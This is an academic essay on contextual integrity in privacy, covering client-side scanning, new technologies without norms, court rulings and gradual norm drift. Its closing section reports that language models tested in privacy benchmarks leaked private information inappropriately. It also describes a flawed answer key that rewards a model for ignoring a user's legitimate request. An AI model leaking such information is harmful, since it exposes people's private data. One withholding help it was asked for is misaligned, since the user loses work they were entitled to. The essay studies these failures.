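Client-side scanning is the hardest of the three cases. Many messaging services encrypt messages so that only the sender and the recipient can read them, and police say this prevents them from detecting crime. A phone with client-side scanning computes a digital fingerprint of each file before encrypting it, and compares it with the fingerprints of known illegal files. If one matches, the system alerts the police. Supporters argue that this harms nobody who obeys the law, because legal messages never leave the phone unencrypted.

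Balsa and Shvartzshnaider reply that the system informs the police about everybody, because if it works, the police can infer from the absence of an alert that it has found nothing illegal on a person's phone. In liberal societies, the police must normally persuade a judge before they intercept someone's messages, so the established transmission principle is "with a warrant". Scanning removes that condition for the whole population, which makes it a prima facie violation.

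Yet scanning might also rescue children. Balsa and Shvartzshnaider acknowledge that breaking an entrenched norm would benefit society where the norm undermines the purposes of its context. They describe the evaluation that would settle the matter, but they don't carry it out for scanning. Doing so would mean weighing the children's interests against the risk that governments would add other material to the list, and that criminals would exploit the scanner to attack people's phones. O'Neill's three conditions do not all favour the same side. The warrant requirement is old and has a well-understood function, which is to make the police justify each search to someone independent. But conditions have changed, because a warrant is less useful to the police if the messages are unreadable.

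While the evidence is this thin, the presumption favors delaying scanning without condemning it, and either delaying it or going ahead can hurt someone. If scanning would have worked as its supporters hope, the delay harms abused children. If a government would have used it to search for dissent, the delay protects people like the Iranian contributor who was afraid to post under her own name. So an established norm can protect vulnerable people, and a critic who wants to weaken the presumption for their sake has to say which norms she means.

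Gaps in the evidence about privacy harms are a further reason to tolerate some obstruction. Balsa (2023), in *Technocracy, pseudoscience & performative compliance*, examined a method from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for organisations to estimate privacy risks by their likelihood and impact. He found that it left the organisation a great deal of discretion, and that researchers have gathered little evidence about harms such as lost autonomy or trust. An organisation can therefore weigh a measured benefit against an unmeasured harm and conclude that a long-established norm should go. A presumption in favour of the norm makes the missing evidence count against the organisation. Unfortunately, missing evidence would also count against the medical student if she asked Wikipedia to change its norms, since nobody has counted the contributors who left.

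### Starting an evaluation without a breach

Later proposals focus on the wrongs that the test misses. *The 7th PrivaCI report* (Engelmann and Shvartzshnaider, 2025) summarises a symposium at which several speakers treated power as an under-theorised part of contextual integrity. Kat Roemmich, Florian Schaub and Kirsten Martin proposed a moral minimum for every context, based on ten capabilities that a life with dignity requires, such as bodily health and affiliation with other people. A flow would be unjust if it pushed anyone below the threshold in any capability, and a gain in one could not make up for a loss in another. In their example from American employment, an information flow that supports workers' health may damage their relations with others.

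They would build this minimum into the theory as a transmission principle. A flow that pushed someone below the threshold would breach a norm by definition, even if it was customary, and the breach would trigger an evaluation. The landlords' letters could fail the test even though landlords had always been free to write them. The proposal requires contextual integrity to accept a standard that holds in every context, but Nissenbaum's evaluation already included general values such as fairness. The main difference is that the analyst would consult the standard at the start.

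Gianclaudio Malgieri, a legal scholar at Leiden, suggested at the same symposium that the theory should measure degrees of vulnerability. He proposed that the law should count someone as vulnerable more readily when the imbalance of power is greater. He acknowledged the risk that if everyone is vulnerable, the word no longer distinguishes anyone.

Neither proposal ensures that anyone checks whether a customary flow falls below the threshold, and people who have lived with it all their lives may not notice. A school could let any pupil ask for a review of how teachers pass on their worries about children, without waiting for a new app. But the old practice overlooks quiet pupils, who are unlikely to ask, so the school would do better to review the practice every few years whether or not anyone complains.

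## Technologies that arrive before any norm, 2019–2025

A school can review an old practice every few years only if it has one. The analyst could judge the mood app by comparing it with an earlier practice, since teachers and pupils had always told the counsellor who was unhappy. Suppose the app's maker now discovers that its software also records how long each child's finger hovers before choosing a face, and offers to estimate from these delays which pupils are becoming depressed. Nobody at the school has ever passed on this kind of information. The analyst can fill in all five parameters for the new flow, but she has no earlier flow to compare it with.

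Without an established norm to compare a new technology with, an analyst cannot determine whether there is a violation. She could borrow a norm from a similar practice, as Nissenbaum did for web search in 2010, or go straight to the evaluative step, as Nissenbaum suggested in 2019. She could also decide that the theory does not apply, as Prégent advises for the most disruptive technologies.

### Nissenbaum's concession

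Nissenbaum conceded in 2019 that for some new flows it "may even be impossible to locate the relevant entrenched norms". Her example was mobile health. Wearable devices measure heart rate continuously, step counters record how a person walks and may reveal problems with muscles and joints, and several new companies handle the data. She accepted that the theory then offers no quick assessment, but claimed that it does no worse than other accounts of privacy in which social norms play a role.

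Prégent reports this as a claim about rival theories in general, but Nissenbaum's wording is narrower. The difference matters because a consent theorist doesn't need a norm to judge a new technology. If the app's maker never asked anyone about the hesitations, a consent theorist can object the day the app is released.

Nissenbaum doubts that such verdicts are worth much because of what she calls data primitives, raw signals that carry no social meaning yet, such as the electrical pulse of a mouse click or a pair of satellite coordinates. She compares them to a mark in wet sand. A passer-by sees a dent, then a man's footprint, and a good tracker may recognise the footprint as that of an escaped prisoner with size 10 feet. Similarly, a pulse can be interpreted as a click, and the click as an order for shoes or a search for syphilis. People have norms about who may learn of the syphilis but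 not about who may receive the pulse. Readings from a "smart" lighting and heating system for large buildings can show where people are, yet its maker insisted that there was no privacy to design into it because its sensors recorded only temperature, light and movement.

Theories of privacy as secrecy or control seem to avoid this problem, since a person can withhold pulse data, or agree to their collection, whatever the data mean. Nissenbaum replies that these theories only postpone it. Nobody defends a right to keep all data from everyone, so a defender of secrecy has to explain which data deserve protection, and that requires knowing what the data mean. She also thinks that treating a person's consent as enough when the signals mean nothing to him "makes a mockery of choice". That is a good argument against relying on consent, but it does not show that a consent theory gives no verdict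 in the cases where hers gives none.

### What raw data reveal

One solution is to protect raw data according to what people can infer from them. American regulators proposed in 2011 to register buyers of ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser, because terrorists had made bombs from it. Nissenbaum argues that privacy rules could work similarly. The department store Target used purchase records to work out which customers were pregnant, so the norms about pregnancy might govern what a shop may do with a list of toiletries and vitamins. She argues that a company's right to hold the shopping list does not settle whether it may infer the pregnancy, but she does not think the norms for inferred information always apply to the raw data.

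However, designers often cannot know in advance what their data will reveal. Colorado and California have responded by adding one particular signal, neural data such as readings of brain activity, to their privacy laws. Margot Hanley, in a talk that Engelmann and Shvartzshnaider summarise, objected that this specifies only one of the five parameters. Keystrokes and eye movements, which are not neural data, can also reveal a person's state of mind.

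Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) argue in *Countering Privacy Nihilism* that people who see no point in sorting data by type are accepting exaggerated claims about artificial intelligence. Sorting would be pointless if software could infer anything from anything, because every click would then need as much protection as a medical record. In one well-known study, researchers paid online workers to complete a standard depression questionnaire, sorted them into depressed and healthy, and trained a model to tell the groups apart by the colours in their social media pictures. A clinician would use such a questionnaire only alongside interviews, examinations and a medical history. Another team inferred from a phone's motion sensor that someone was walking, and then inferred an emotion from the walk, so any error in the first inference carried over into the second.

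These examples justify suspicion of software that claims to detect depression from slow typing. But an unreliable inference can do as much harm as a true one, for instance if the software wrongly marks a boy as depressed and his teachers start to treat him differently. Some inferences are sound, and others will improve, so the analyst still needs a way to judge information flows that no norm covers.

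### Web search and the library

Search companies began to log what each person looked for before there were settled norms about it. In her 2010 book, Nissenbaum therefore compared the Web with libraries, since she regarded both as public repositories of knowledge and information. Library ethics require strict confidentiality about what readers look up and borrow. In *Introduction*, an editorial for a journal on intellectual freedom and privacy, Zimmer writes that most librarians track readers little, keep records only briefly and generally let people browse anonymously. Nissenbaum concluded that web searches should be equally confidential.

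Prégent calls this the problem of invalid comparison. On Nissenbaum's own account, a norm deserves respect because people have shaped it over time to serve a particular context. That reason no longer holds when an analyst applies the norm to a different context. Prégent accepts that a library can judge its computerised loan records by the rules for its paper ones, because the context has stayed the same. But she thinks an analyst who treats a search engine as a library is picking out the similarities and ignoring the differences.

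Another analyst could compare search engines to newspapers, magazines, broadcasters or the Yellow Pages. These are also public repositories of information, and Prégent takes their guiding principle to be open access. By that standard, a company that logs searches does not depart from any established norm.

Even if analysts agreed to treat online search like a library, they could still disagree about which norms apply. Prégent calls this the problem of the prevailing norm. An analyst who looked to the Patriot Act instead of the librarians' professional code could approve of state access to searches. Diamantis adds that libraries demand identification. Following library practice might therefore require people to give their names before searching, which would leave them with less privacy than they have now.

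| Search compared with | Norm borrowed | What follows for searches |
|---|---|---|
| A library, by its professional code | Strict confidentiality | The company keeps queries to itself |
| A library, under the Patriot Act | Confidentiality, except from the government | The state may obtain queries |
| A library, when someone borrows | Readers identify themselves | People give their names before searching |
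| Newspapers or broadcasting | Open access | The company may log and share queries |

Analysts could choose any of these comparisons in good faith without noticing that the choice decides the case, and Prégent warns that a dishonest analyst could pick a verdict first and then choose the comparison that supports it.

Part of her objection depends on treating the Web as a context of its own. Nissenbaum did use the phrase "in the context of the Web", but by 2015 she had rejected the idea that a technology platform is a context. She had already warned in her 2011 essay that thinking of the internet as mainly commercial would limit what people could ask of it on privacy. If a platform is not a context, someone who looks up a disease online is doing what readers once did in a reference room, with a new tool, and the comparison stays within one context. Prégent accepts the library's standalone computer,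 and it is hard to say at what point between that computer and a search engine the context changed.

This reply works for a search about the disease, but people also use search engines to find plumbers, cinema times and former classmates, which nobody did in a reference room. A comparison that suits one query may be wrong for the next, so the library's norm cannot cover every search.

### A practice that nobody flags

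A defender of the theory can answer that an analyst who picks the wrong comparison will still catch the mistake in the evaluative step, when she must judge the new practice on its merits.

Prégent replies that the analyst evaluates only practices she has flagged as departing from existing norms. If she compares the search company with a newspaper, she finds no departure, and the analysis ends. The company can then say its practice has passed a test of contextual integrity, although nobody has asked whether the practice harms anyone.

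Too strict a comparison leads the analyst to carry out an unnecessary evaluation, but too lenient a comparison is worse because it leads her to skip a necessary one. She should therefore try every reasonable comparison and evaluate the practice if any of them shows a departure, much as she tested the mood scores against education, health care and family life. Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider's glossary partly provides for this by requiring an evaluation when no norm covers a flow, but an analyst who believes that the newspaper norm covers web search will not think the rule applies to her. Prégent has found a real fault in the procedure, but users could correct it by evaluating every practice that lacks a predecessor in the same context.

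### When the technology changes the values

The correction would not satisfy Prégent, because she thinks some technologies, which philosophers call socially disruptive, also change the values an analyst would use to evaluate them. Her examples include civil aviation, the World Wide Web, the contraceptive pill and the atomic bomb. For a time after such a technology arrives, the old norms and values no longer apply and the new ones are still forming. Prégent concludes that analysts can use contextual integrity to judge the technology only after the context has settled.

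Nissenbaum's best reply to Austin was that contextual purposes and general values could still condemn surveillance after people had got used to it. That reply fails if the technology changes those purposes and values too. Suppose a generation of children grows up tapping a face in an app every morning. As adults, they may care much more about being noticed than about choosing when to confide in someone. They would then approve of the app because of values it had helped to create.

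It is less clear that many technologies are this disruptive. Prégent admits that she gives no threshold for how much disruption puts a technology beyond the theory's reach, and that it may be hard to tell early on whether a new one qualifies. Search engines changed how people find things out, but people still want to read about an illness without their employer knowing. When a technology arrives, the old values are still there, and an analyst can apply them. It is fair to ask whether an analyst should, since many people in 1960 judged the pill by ideas about marriage that have since changed. But every theory that relies on present values has this difficulty, which is a reason to repeat the evaluation later rather than refuse to make one.

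Prégent proposes forbidding comparisons across contexts. This would prevent the manipulation she fears, but it would also leave many new technologies without any assessment under the theory. She calls for other methods to fill the gap but does not supply one.

### Judging a flow without an old norm

By 2019, Nissenbaum had loosened her own procedure. In her view, many new practices are hard to compare with anything earlier, and an analyst can evaluate them without a predecessor. The analyst describes the flow by its five parameters and then directly assesses interests, values and purposes. Nissenbaum did this briefly for targeted advertising, without asking what it had replaced. She wrote that it serves advertising networks while arguably harming the people they profile, that researchers have found it discriminates by sex and race, and that it seems to reduce people's trust in online shopping,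 which undermines the purposes of a marketplace.

Engelmann and Nissenbaum make the point more formally in two footnotes. In one, they grant that norms do not govern every possible flow, so it may be indeterminate whether a given flow is appropriate. In the other, they say that a flow can still be legitimate or illegitimate without an entrenched norm, depending on whether it supports the ends and values of its context. The school's analyst can therefore say that the hesitation data would do pupils more harm than good, even though she cannot say that they violate a norm.

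Researchers find it hard to stop looking for a norm first. At a symposium in May 2025, a Cornell team including Engelmann and Nissenbaum presented a study of dashcam footage from New York. Blurring faces did not hide who was a street food vendor or a delivery cyclist, and the team showed how easily someone could map where such workers gather. But according to Engelmann and Shvartzshnaider, the team held that it needed to know the relevant norms before it could definitively call a flow appropriate or not, and suggested using vignette surveys to find them. A survey about a technology few people have thought about will mostly collect first reactions, which are a poor substitute for a norm people have lived with. Direct evaluation would let the team ask immediately what happens to a street vendor when anyone can look up where she works.

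When there is no old norm to compare a new practice with, the theory loses both its quick first check and its presumption in favour of existing norms. The analyst must then weigh values, which Rule thought could not produce a single answer. Nissenbaum offers a partial substitute that does not depend on how old a norm is. She puts the burden of proof on the companies that process data, which must show that the results of their computations do no harm and meet people's expectations.

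### Old obligations and new tools

Mussgnug doubts that the norms are missing as often as people think. He argues that writers on the ethics of artificial intelligence treat it as if no moral rules yet applied and draw up new principles for it, overlooking the rules that already govern the settings where people use it. One review counted two hundred sets of such principles. Mussgnug quotes the computer ethicist Donald Gotterbarn, who joked in 1991 that if every misdeed with a computer belongs to computer ethics, then robbing someone with a scalpel is a problem of medical ethics.

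Mussgnug's clearest case is the mental health chatbot. Companies offer these programs as comparable to therapy, people confide in them, and some companies share what they learn for targeted marketing. American health privacy rules have not been enforced against these companies. Mussgnug holds them to the norms of therapy, though an analyst might suppose that no norms exist for conversations with software. This comparison is less arbitrary than the one with the library, because the companies made it themselves. Engelmann and Nissenbaum similarly suggest that when someone in a new flow acts in a familiar role, such as teacher or lawyer, the obligations of that role can apply.

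Mussgnug's other main case involves no familiar role. Programmers have trained models to estimate poverty from satellite images and mobile phone data, which is much cheaper than a household survey. Development economists had long expected anyone who measures poverty to check the measure and explain its limits, but the programmers commonly did neither. Later research found that such models underestimate extreme poverty, so aid could go to the wrong places, and the people who missed out might not understand the decision well enough to challenge it. The existing norm was enough to identify the problem, because the estimates served the same purpose as the surveys.

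These cases show a danger in Prégent's advice. If unprecedented technologies are exempt from the test, a company that wants to avoid the norms of therapy has a reason to call its chatbot unprecedented. An analyst should therefore want evidence that a technology is unprecedented before accepting the claim.

Mussgnug's approach can err in the opposite direction, though. He declines to define contexts, and considers the most useful notion of a context to be whichever picks out settings with rich, established norms. Anyone who looks for contexts this way is bound to find norms, even for information flows that those norms fit badly. The New York street vendor has no professional code to protect her. Researchers designing a survey about generative AI in 2025 could not settle what role a chatbot plays as the sender of information, so it is not obvious whose obligations a general-purpose chatbot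 should inherit.

### Testing an analogy by its purpose

Prégent is right that a norm loses its authority when an analyst moves it to another context, but the reason behind the norm may still apply there. Librarians keep loans confidential because people who think someone is watching may avoid books they would otherwise read. People may avoid searching online for a disease or a banned political party for the same reason, so the case for confidentiality applies to search companies too. Libraries also show that an institution can help people find things without keeping a long record of what they wanted.

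A library's demand for identification does not carry over to a search engine, because a library needs to know who has its books to get them back, and a search engine lends nothing. State access under the Patriot Act serves security, which is not a purpose of libraries. An analyst should therefore consider security among the general values in her evaluation, where people will disagree about its weight, rather than treat state access as part of what a library is.

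The newspaper comparison fails because open access describes what newspapers publish, which flows from editors to readers, whereas a search query flows from the reader to the company. The right comparison is with what publishers knew about their readers. Publishers learned nothing about someone who paid cash at a kiosk, but magazines have long rented out their subscriber lists, and a search company could fairly cite that practice. The analyst would then have to ask whether renting out the lists served journalism or merely brought in money.

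Purposes can rule out some bad analogies, but only where people roughly agree on the purpose. Google could say that its search engine exists to bring buyers and sellers together, which is plausible when somebody searches for shoes but much less so when she searches for information about syphilis. The analogy between search engines and libraries also supports Nissenbaum's argument less than she wanted. Once the analyst has identified the reason for library confidentiality, she could apply it to the search company directly. The library's long history gives her no presumption against the search company, because the company is not a library.

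Analogies remain useful for finding reasons that an analyst might otherwise miss. Nora Becker of TU Dortmund has developed a decision tree for privacy disputes, but it stalls when there is no clear case to compare. She proposes building a collection of worked examples, which would help most if each example recorded why the old norm existed.

The analyst has two plausible comparisons for the hesitation data. A teacher who notices that a girl is slow to answer may mention it to the counsellor without asking her. A doctor who wants to screen the girl for depression asks first, because a diagnosis can stay with a patient for years and a wrong one can do serious harm. The app's maker is offering to estimate depression, so the doctor's reason for asking applies, whatever the software measures. That reason is stronger if nobody has shown that hesitation is a sign of depression.

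## Courts and gradual change in norms, 2021–2025

The app's maker could argue with the analyst about the hesitation data, or it could wait for norms to change. It could switch on the timer in a few willing schools, describe it as a way to spot accidental taps, and save the depression estimates for a later update. Three years later, teachers may find it normal for an app to time children's answers. An analyst who then looked for the entrenched norm would find one that favored the maker.

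Lisa Austin warned in 2003 that habit could weaken a privacy standard based on norms. Most legal limits do not change with the conduct they restrict. A factory cannot raise the permitted level of lead in a river by discharging more. But if the law allowed "as much lead as local people are used to", the factory could raise the limit a little every year, because each year's discharge would help to justify the next. In the 2020s, American legal scholars asked what would happen if companies weakened a norm-based privacy standard on purpose, and whether courts would stop them.

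### Creepiness

Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, thinks privacy is about power, because whoever holds information about people gains power over them. In a 2021 book he spent five pages on contextual integrity and, according to Diamantis, described it as a manipulable "theory of creepy". *What Privacy Isn't* (2021), a chapter of that book, argues that creepiness is a bad test of whether privacy is at risk, and Richards gave examples in an interview, The Markup's *Why Privacy Matters* (2022). People find some harmless things creepy at first, such as eating raw fish. They also cannot react to what they never see, so someone marked down by a secret scoring system learns only that she didn't get the mortgage. And powerful companies can change what people find creepy. Richards accuses Facebook of "running a long con" to make people accept practices they would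 have refused if asked at the start.

The raw fish and mortgage examples do little to weaken contextual integrity, because under the theory a flow's appropriateness depends on norms and purposes, and unease is at most a clue. An analyst who learns of a secret score can fill in the flow's five parameters and record a violation, even if the applicant never suspected anything. The point about Facebook is more serious. Norms vary with time and place, much as feelings of creepiness do, and a company with hundreds of millions of users can make a practice usual simply by adopting it.

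Richards would rather impose a duty of loyalty on companies, like the one lawyers owe their clients. A company would have to use people's data in their best interests, and it could not escape the duty by getting them used to worse treatment.

### Nicks and chops

*Privacy Nicks* (Hartzog et al., 2024) explained how norms could shift even if no company planned it. It calls a large and sudden loss of privacy a "chop". Clearview's database of faces was one, because it suddenly let the police identify strangers from a photograph. A "nick" exposes people slightly more than before and carries little immediate risk. For example, some summer camps use facial recognition to send parents the camp photographs that show their child. Parents already expect the staff to watch their children closely, so this changes little. But when a school later proposes the same software, those parents may see no reason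 to object.

Hartzog and colleagues argue that American law overlooks nicks for three reasons. Courts want evidence of a definite harm, which a nick seldom causes. They treat people who click "I agree", or who go out in public, as having waived their objections. They also judge each act separately, by its effect on the person in front of them, so nobody is held responsible for the combined effect. When the Supreme Court gave weight to whether thermal imagers were in general public use, Justice John Paul Stevens dissented, calling this perverse because the threat to privacy would probably grow as such devices spread.

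Contextual integrity handles the first of these problems better than American law does, because a prima facie violation does not require harm. An analyst studying the summer camp would notice that the children's faces now go to a software company that did not receive them before. But someone has to request the analysis while the change is still new, and people seldom do so for holiday photographs.

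The evidence that nicks change attitudes comes mostly from general psychology. Repeated exposure tends to make people like things more and believe false claims more. In experiments by Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe, people who learned that a practice was more frequent also judged it more normal, in a sense that includes approval. People who keep using a service they distrust may also persuade themselves that it is not so bad. Hartzog and colleagues admit that researchers have yet to track attitudes to surveillance over many years, and that the strength of the effect is uncertain. As suggestive evidence, they note that the public mocked Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera, in 2013, but met Meta's later camera glasses, made with Ray-Ban, with more excitement than horror. Familiarity could explain the difference, but the newer glasses also looked better, which could explain it too.

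### A neutral judge

Diamantis made the fullest case that contextual integrity would fail in court. He works in the tradition of legal realism, so he predicts what judges will do with a rule instead of asking what the rule correctly requires. He imagines a conscientious, impartial judge who has to apply contextual integrity as law in disputes between individuals and companies that collect data. Diamantis thinks assuming an impartial judge is generous to the theory, because he believes real judges lean towards business.

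The judge must first decide what the context is, then weigh many values without a ranking. Diamantis counts four parties to a Google search: the person searching, Google, the websites in the results and the advertisers. Each would describe the setting differently, and each would be partly right. The theory's advocates usually adopt the user's description, treating people on Google as researchers and Facebook friends as friends. A neutral judge cannot do the same, since Nissenbaum herself denies that any one party is the sole arbiter of context. She suggests consulting philosophers and social theorists, but they also disagree with one another.

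A complicated and uncertain test favours whoever can pay for better lawyers. Nissenbaum said in 2011 that only a handful of experts could fully explain some information flows, and Diamantis expects most of them to work for whoever pays the most. Companies also have the advantage of wanting much the same thing in every case, while individuals' complaints vary. And a company designs the setting long before anyone sues. A judge who wants written evidence of what both sides expected will probably turn to the company's privacy policy, although Nissenbaum developed her theory partly because people don't read these policies.

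Diamantis then considers what happens over many cases. If a company changes a practice gradually, nobody sees a departure from the norm, so nobody sues, and the new practice eventually becomes the norm. He quotes Nissenbaum's 2010 concession that the framework seems to offer "no buffer against insidious shifts", and her hope that robust social structures would prevent them. He says the theory's proponents have not answered the problem. This is a little unfair, given Nissenbaum's reply to Austin, but if a plaintiff cannot point to a broken norm, the judge may never reach the evaluative step.

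Mistakes also last longer when they favour companies. If a judge wrongly forbids a flow, the company can slightly change any of its five parameters and try again. But the people harmed by a flow that a judge wrongly permits cannot change the practice to force a new hearing. As everyone gets used to the flow, the next judge finds that it conforms to the norm. Diamantis calls this a one-way ratchet, and adds that most American privacy statutes worsen the problem by not letting individuals sue.

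Diamantis doubts that precedent would gradually correct such mistakes, as it might in other areas of law, because a ruling about one context gives little guidance on another. Nissenbaum recommends deciding conflicts between contexts case by case. Some researchers find that expectations also vary with age, gender and personal history, so a ruling for one patient might not even settle the matter for another.

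This argument partly counts against the ratchet. If rulings apply only within their own context, a wrong decision about search engines does not allow hospitals to do the same. But a company that operates in ten contexts can afford to fight in all of them, while an individual usually has only her own case. Diamantis also says little about regulators and campaign groups, which go to court repeatedly and can learn from their defeats as companies do. They could reduce the imbalance if they had the money and the legal power to bring enough cases.

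### One wrong ruling in ten

An invented example shows how the ratchet works. At first only the counsellor sees the mood scores. Each year the app's maker tries to send them one step further: to form teachers, then to all staff, the local education authority, a university research team, and finally a company that sells tutoring. It can try a new step only after the previous one has been allowed. Someone sues every year, and a correct application of the test would always forbid the new step, but the judge wrongly allows it one time in ten.

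Suppose that a step becomes the new norm as soon as a judge allows it, that nothing ever moves the norm back, and that each year's mistake is independent of the others. The chance that the judges make no mistake in 22 years is 0.9 multiplied by itself 22 times, or about 0.1. So the chance of at least one step is

1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90.

Over 50 years the maker can expect 50 × 0.1 = 5 steps, enough for the scores to reach the tutoring company. Each judge compared the new step only with the one before, so none approved sending a counsellor's records to a tutoring company.

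Now suppose every judge starts again from the original norm, and the maker asks each year to include the form teachers. The judges are no more careful than before.

| | An allowed step becomes the norm | Each judge starts from the original norm |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a wrong ruling in any year | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong rulings expected in 50 years | 5 | 5 |
| Who sees the scores in year 50 | On average, five further recipients | Only the counsellor (90%), or form teachers too (10%) |

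With a fixed baseline, the forbidden flow is allowed about 10 per cent of the time, and the next ruling usually forbids it again. Mistakes accumulate only in the first column, although judges make the same number in both.

The ten per cent figure is made up, and Diamantis offers no estimate. Halving it would halve the expected number of steps to two and a half, so better judges would slow the ratchet but not stop it. The assumption that nothing moves the norm back matters more. If a new law or a public outcry pushed it back one step every ten years or so, the steps in each direction would cancel out on average. Lotus and Google Buzz both faced such outcries. The maker might also give up after losing several expensive cases, and a judge who looked up the history might ask how far the scores had already travelled.

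### Whether rulings change what people expect

Diamantis predicts how judges would apply a rule that American law has not adopted, so there are no decisions to test his prediction against. The nearest evidence comes from research on the Katz test. If the ratchet argument is right, people's expectations of privacy should shift after a court rules.

In *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity*, Kugler and Strahilevitz (2017) tested whether court rulings change people's expectations of privacy. They surveyed Americans just before Riley v. California, just after it, and one and two years later. In that case, the Supreme Court restricted police searches of the phones of people they arrest. The decision was clear, unanimous, surprising and widely reported, so it should have changed expectations if any ruling could. Just afterwards, the 40 per cent of people who had heard of the case expected slightly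 more privacy in their phones, but only on the exact question the Court had decided. The effect had disappeared a year later.

This is good evidence against the assumption that a norm resets as soon as a judge rules. It is weaker evidence against Diamantis, because Riley restricted police searches, and few people notice a search that doesn't take place. By contrast, if a court permits a company's practice, customers keep encountering it every day. Kugler and Strahilevitz also distinguish the quick effect they tested from a slow one they did not test, in which expectations change over decades through police behaviour and popular culture. The slow effect is closer to what Diamantis and Hartzog and colleagues have in mind. If a permitted step took ten years to become normal, each step would take the app's maker about twenty years instead of ten, since it already waits ten years on average for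 a wrong ruling.

Jacobi and Jaeger (2025), in *Katz's Imperfect Circle*, also found little sign that court decisions or government action shape what people expect, with one exception. But people were significantly more likely to believe in a particular privacy right when told that a majority believed in it than when told that only a minority did. A poster on the same research, *Katz's Imperfect Circle* (2024), gives a sample of only 118 American adults, recruited online, so the results need to be replicated. If the finding holds, a company might shift privacy expectations more by announcing that most of its customers are happy than by winning a lawsuit.

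Jacobi and Jaeger also think judges are likely to mistake their own expectations for society's. A judge who has put a camera on her front door may find other people's cameras unremarkable, whatever the public thinks. They recommend that courts rely on proper surveys, which would help with this mistake, but not once the public had also got used to the cameras.

In Riley, and again in Chatrie in 2026, the Supreme Court protected people's phone data long after carrying a phone had become ordinary. This suggests that its privacy protections do not always weaken as norms change. Both decisions restrained the police, however, while Diamantis is mainly worried about companies.

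### Consent as a baseline

Diamantis suggests that some other theories offer a more stable standard. For example, a judge can ask whether a person consented, and that question stays the same however attitudes change. But he does not claim that consent or any other standard would protect privacy better overall. He grants that every rival may be worse, and that contextual integrity may erode privacy more slowly than they do. He leaves open which theory would protect privacy best, which is what a legislator most needs to know because she has to choose some rule, even a flawed one.

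Consent also erodes, because even if the question of whether people agreed stays the same, the company writes the terms they accept. Hartzog and colleagues argue that people who face constant requests for consent stop taking them seriously. Richards adds that people click "I agree" because they want to read the article, and then blame themselves for having no privacy. If a school's only rule were notice and choice, the app's maker could add one recipient to its terms each September without waiting for a judge to make a mistake. Parents would click "I agree", and the tutoring company would have the scores in five years instead of fifty.

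A stricter law could require the app's maker to ask parents separately about each new recipient and let them refuse without losing the app. This would slow the maker down considerably, but someone would have to decide which flows deserve a separate question, and that decision would depend on what parents already take for granted. Nissenbaum argued in 2011 that consent needs a background of substantive norms for each context. Consent provides a firm baseline mainly against companies that tell people nothing.

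### Three repairs

Diamantis offers three changes that might reduce the danger, and doubts whether the result would still be contextual integrity.

A judge could describe every context from the point of view of one party, presumably the person whose data it is. This would remove only some of the rival descriptions, because people use Facebook for different purposes, such as seeing friends, selling furniture or organising a protest. Diamantis objects that the theory would then protect one party's perception of the context instead of the social context itself. He has a point. Nissenbaum rejected the business-model reading of "context" because it let one side set the standard. The change also wouldn't stop norms from shifting through habit, because the pupils may get used to the app before anyone else does.

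Advocates could instead rank the values in the evaluative step. In Diamantis's example, individual dignity comes first, except when the stakes for efficiency or security are very high. Judges would still argue about what dignity means and which stakes count as very high, but they would have fewer ways to reach the result they wanted. He worries that a ranking might reduce the theory to its top-ranked value. This seems too pessimistic, because a judge could put dignity first and still need to consider the context to decide what dignity requires of a doctor or a teacher.

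In terms of the invented example, both of these changes would lower the judges' error rate. They would leave the baseline free to move.

Finally, he proposes banning some practices outright, such as facial recognition in public places, even if people become used to them. Hartzog and colleagues reach the same conclusion and point to Portland, San Francisco and Oakland, which have already banned some uses of facial recognition. A ban fixes the baseline, so a judge's mistake in one case does not become the starting point for the next. But it covers only what its drafters thought of, and a company barred from recognising faces could try to recognise people by how they walk.

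Diamantis thinks fixed prohibitions would take away some of the theory's prized relativism. But a few rules based on the general values Nissenbaum already weighs would be consistent with it. Some of her allies have gone further. Under the moral minimum that Schaub proposed with Roemmich and Martin, even a contextually appropriate flow must secure people's dignity (Schaub 2026). Martin, who has written several papers with Nissenbaum, evidently regards a fixed minimum as compatible with the theory.

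Diamantis leaves it to the theory's advocates to say which changes they could accept. They have rarely engaged with their critics. In September 2025 he searched the work of Nissenbaum and her regular co-authors, at least 55 people in all. He found only six papers that cited the critics he discusses, and just one of those acknowledged the criticism.

A fixed baseline holds even when the norm deserves to change, a drawback Diamantis barely mentions. If Parliament had put open voting beyond revision in 1860, the tenants who wanted a secret ballot would have waited even longer. Prohibitions therefore suit practices that people have strong reason to rule out permanently, while a norm that may need correcting should stay open to challenge. The school could forbid anyone to sell the children's mood scores, whatever parents come to tolerate, and still let pupils and staff reconsider which teachers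 may see them. Pupils and staff should compare any proposed change with the school's original arrangement as well as with last year's.

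## Language models tested against contextual norms, 2023–2026

When staff at the school reconsider which teachers may see the mood scores, a person still decides what to send. Suppose the counsellor lets an AI assistant handle her email. It can read her inbox, her case notes and the scores, and it keeps a memory of earlier conversations. A form teacher writes to ask why the girl missed two lessons, and the assistant drafts a reply with access to the whole term's records.

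Older ideas of privacy give little guidance to the builders of an AI assistant that helps a counsellor email a girl's doctor about her scores. If the assistant treats the scores as secret, it cannot help write the email. If it relies on consent, it has to ask about every line of every message, and the counsellor might as well write the email herself. Contextual integrity fits the job better because it judges a disclosure by its sender, recipient, subject, type of information and terms, all of which a program can record. From 2023, researchers used the theory to test large language models, the programs behind such assistants. But scoring these tests requires a set of correct answers, which the theory does not provide.

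### Where the answer key comes from

In most of these tests, or benchmarks, researchers ask a model to write a message for a given task and recipient, and supply a file of personal facts. They mark each fact as one the message needs or one it should leave out. A second model then lists the facts the message reveals. The researchers report both leaks and omissions, because a model could avoid all leaks by sending no facts, or all omissions by sending every fact.

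ConfAIde, from 2023, took its answer key partly from a survey. It asked language models to rate Martin and Nissenbaum's vignettes and compared the models' ratings with people's. In other parts of the test, GPT-4 revealed private information inappropriately 39 per cent of the time, according to *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025). PrivacyLens, from 2024, drew on American statutes about health, education and financial records, supplemented by survey answers. It found that models could recognise a norm when asked about it and still break it while carrying out a user's instructions. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the faults in the PrivacyLens answer key. A woman wants to send a fertility clinic the details it needs for her consultation, but the key marks those details as sensitive, so a model scores well by ignoring her request.

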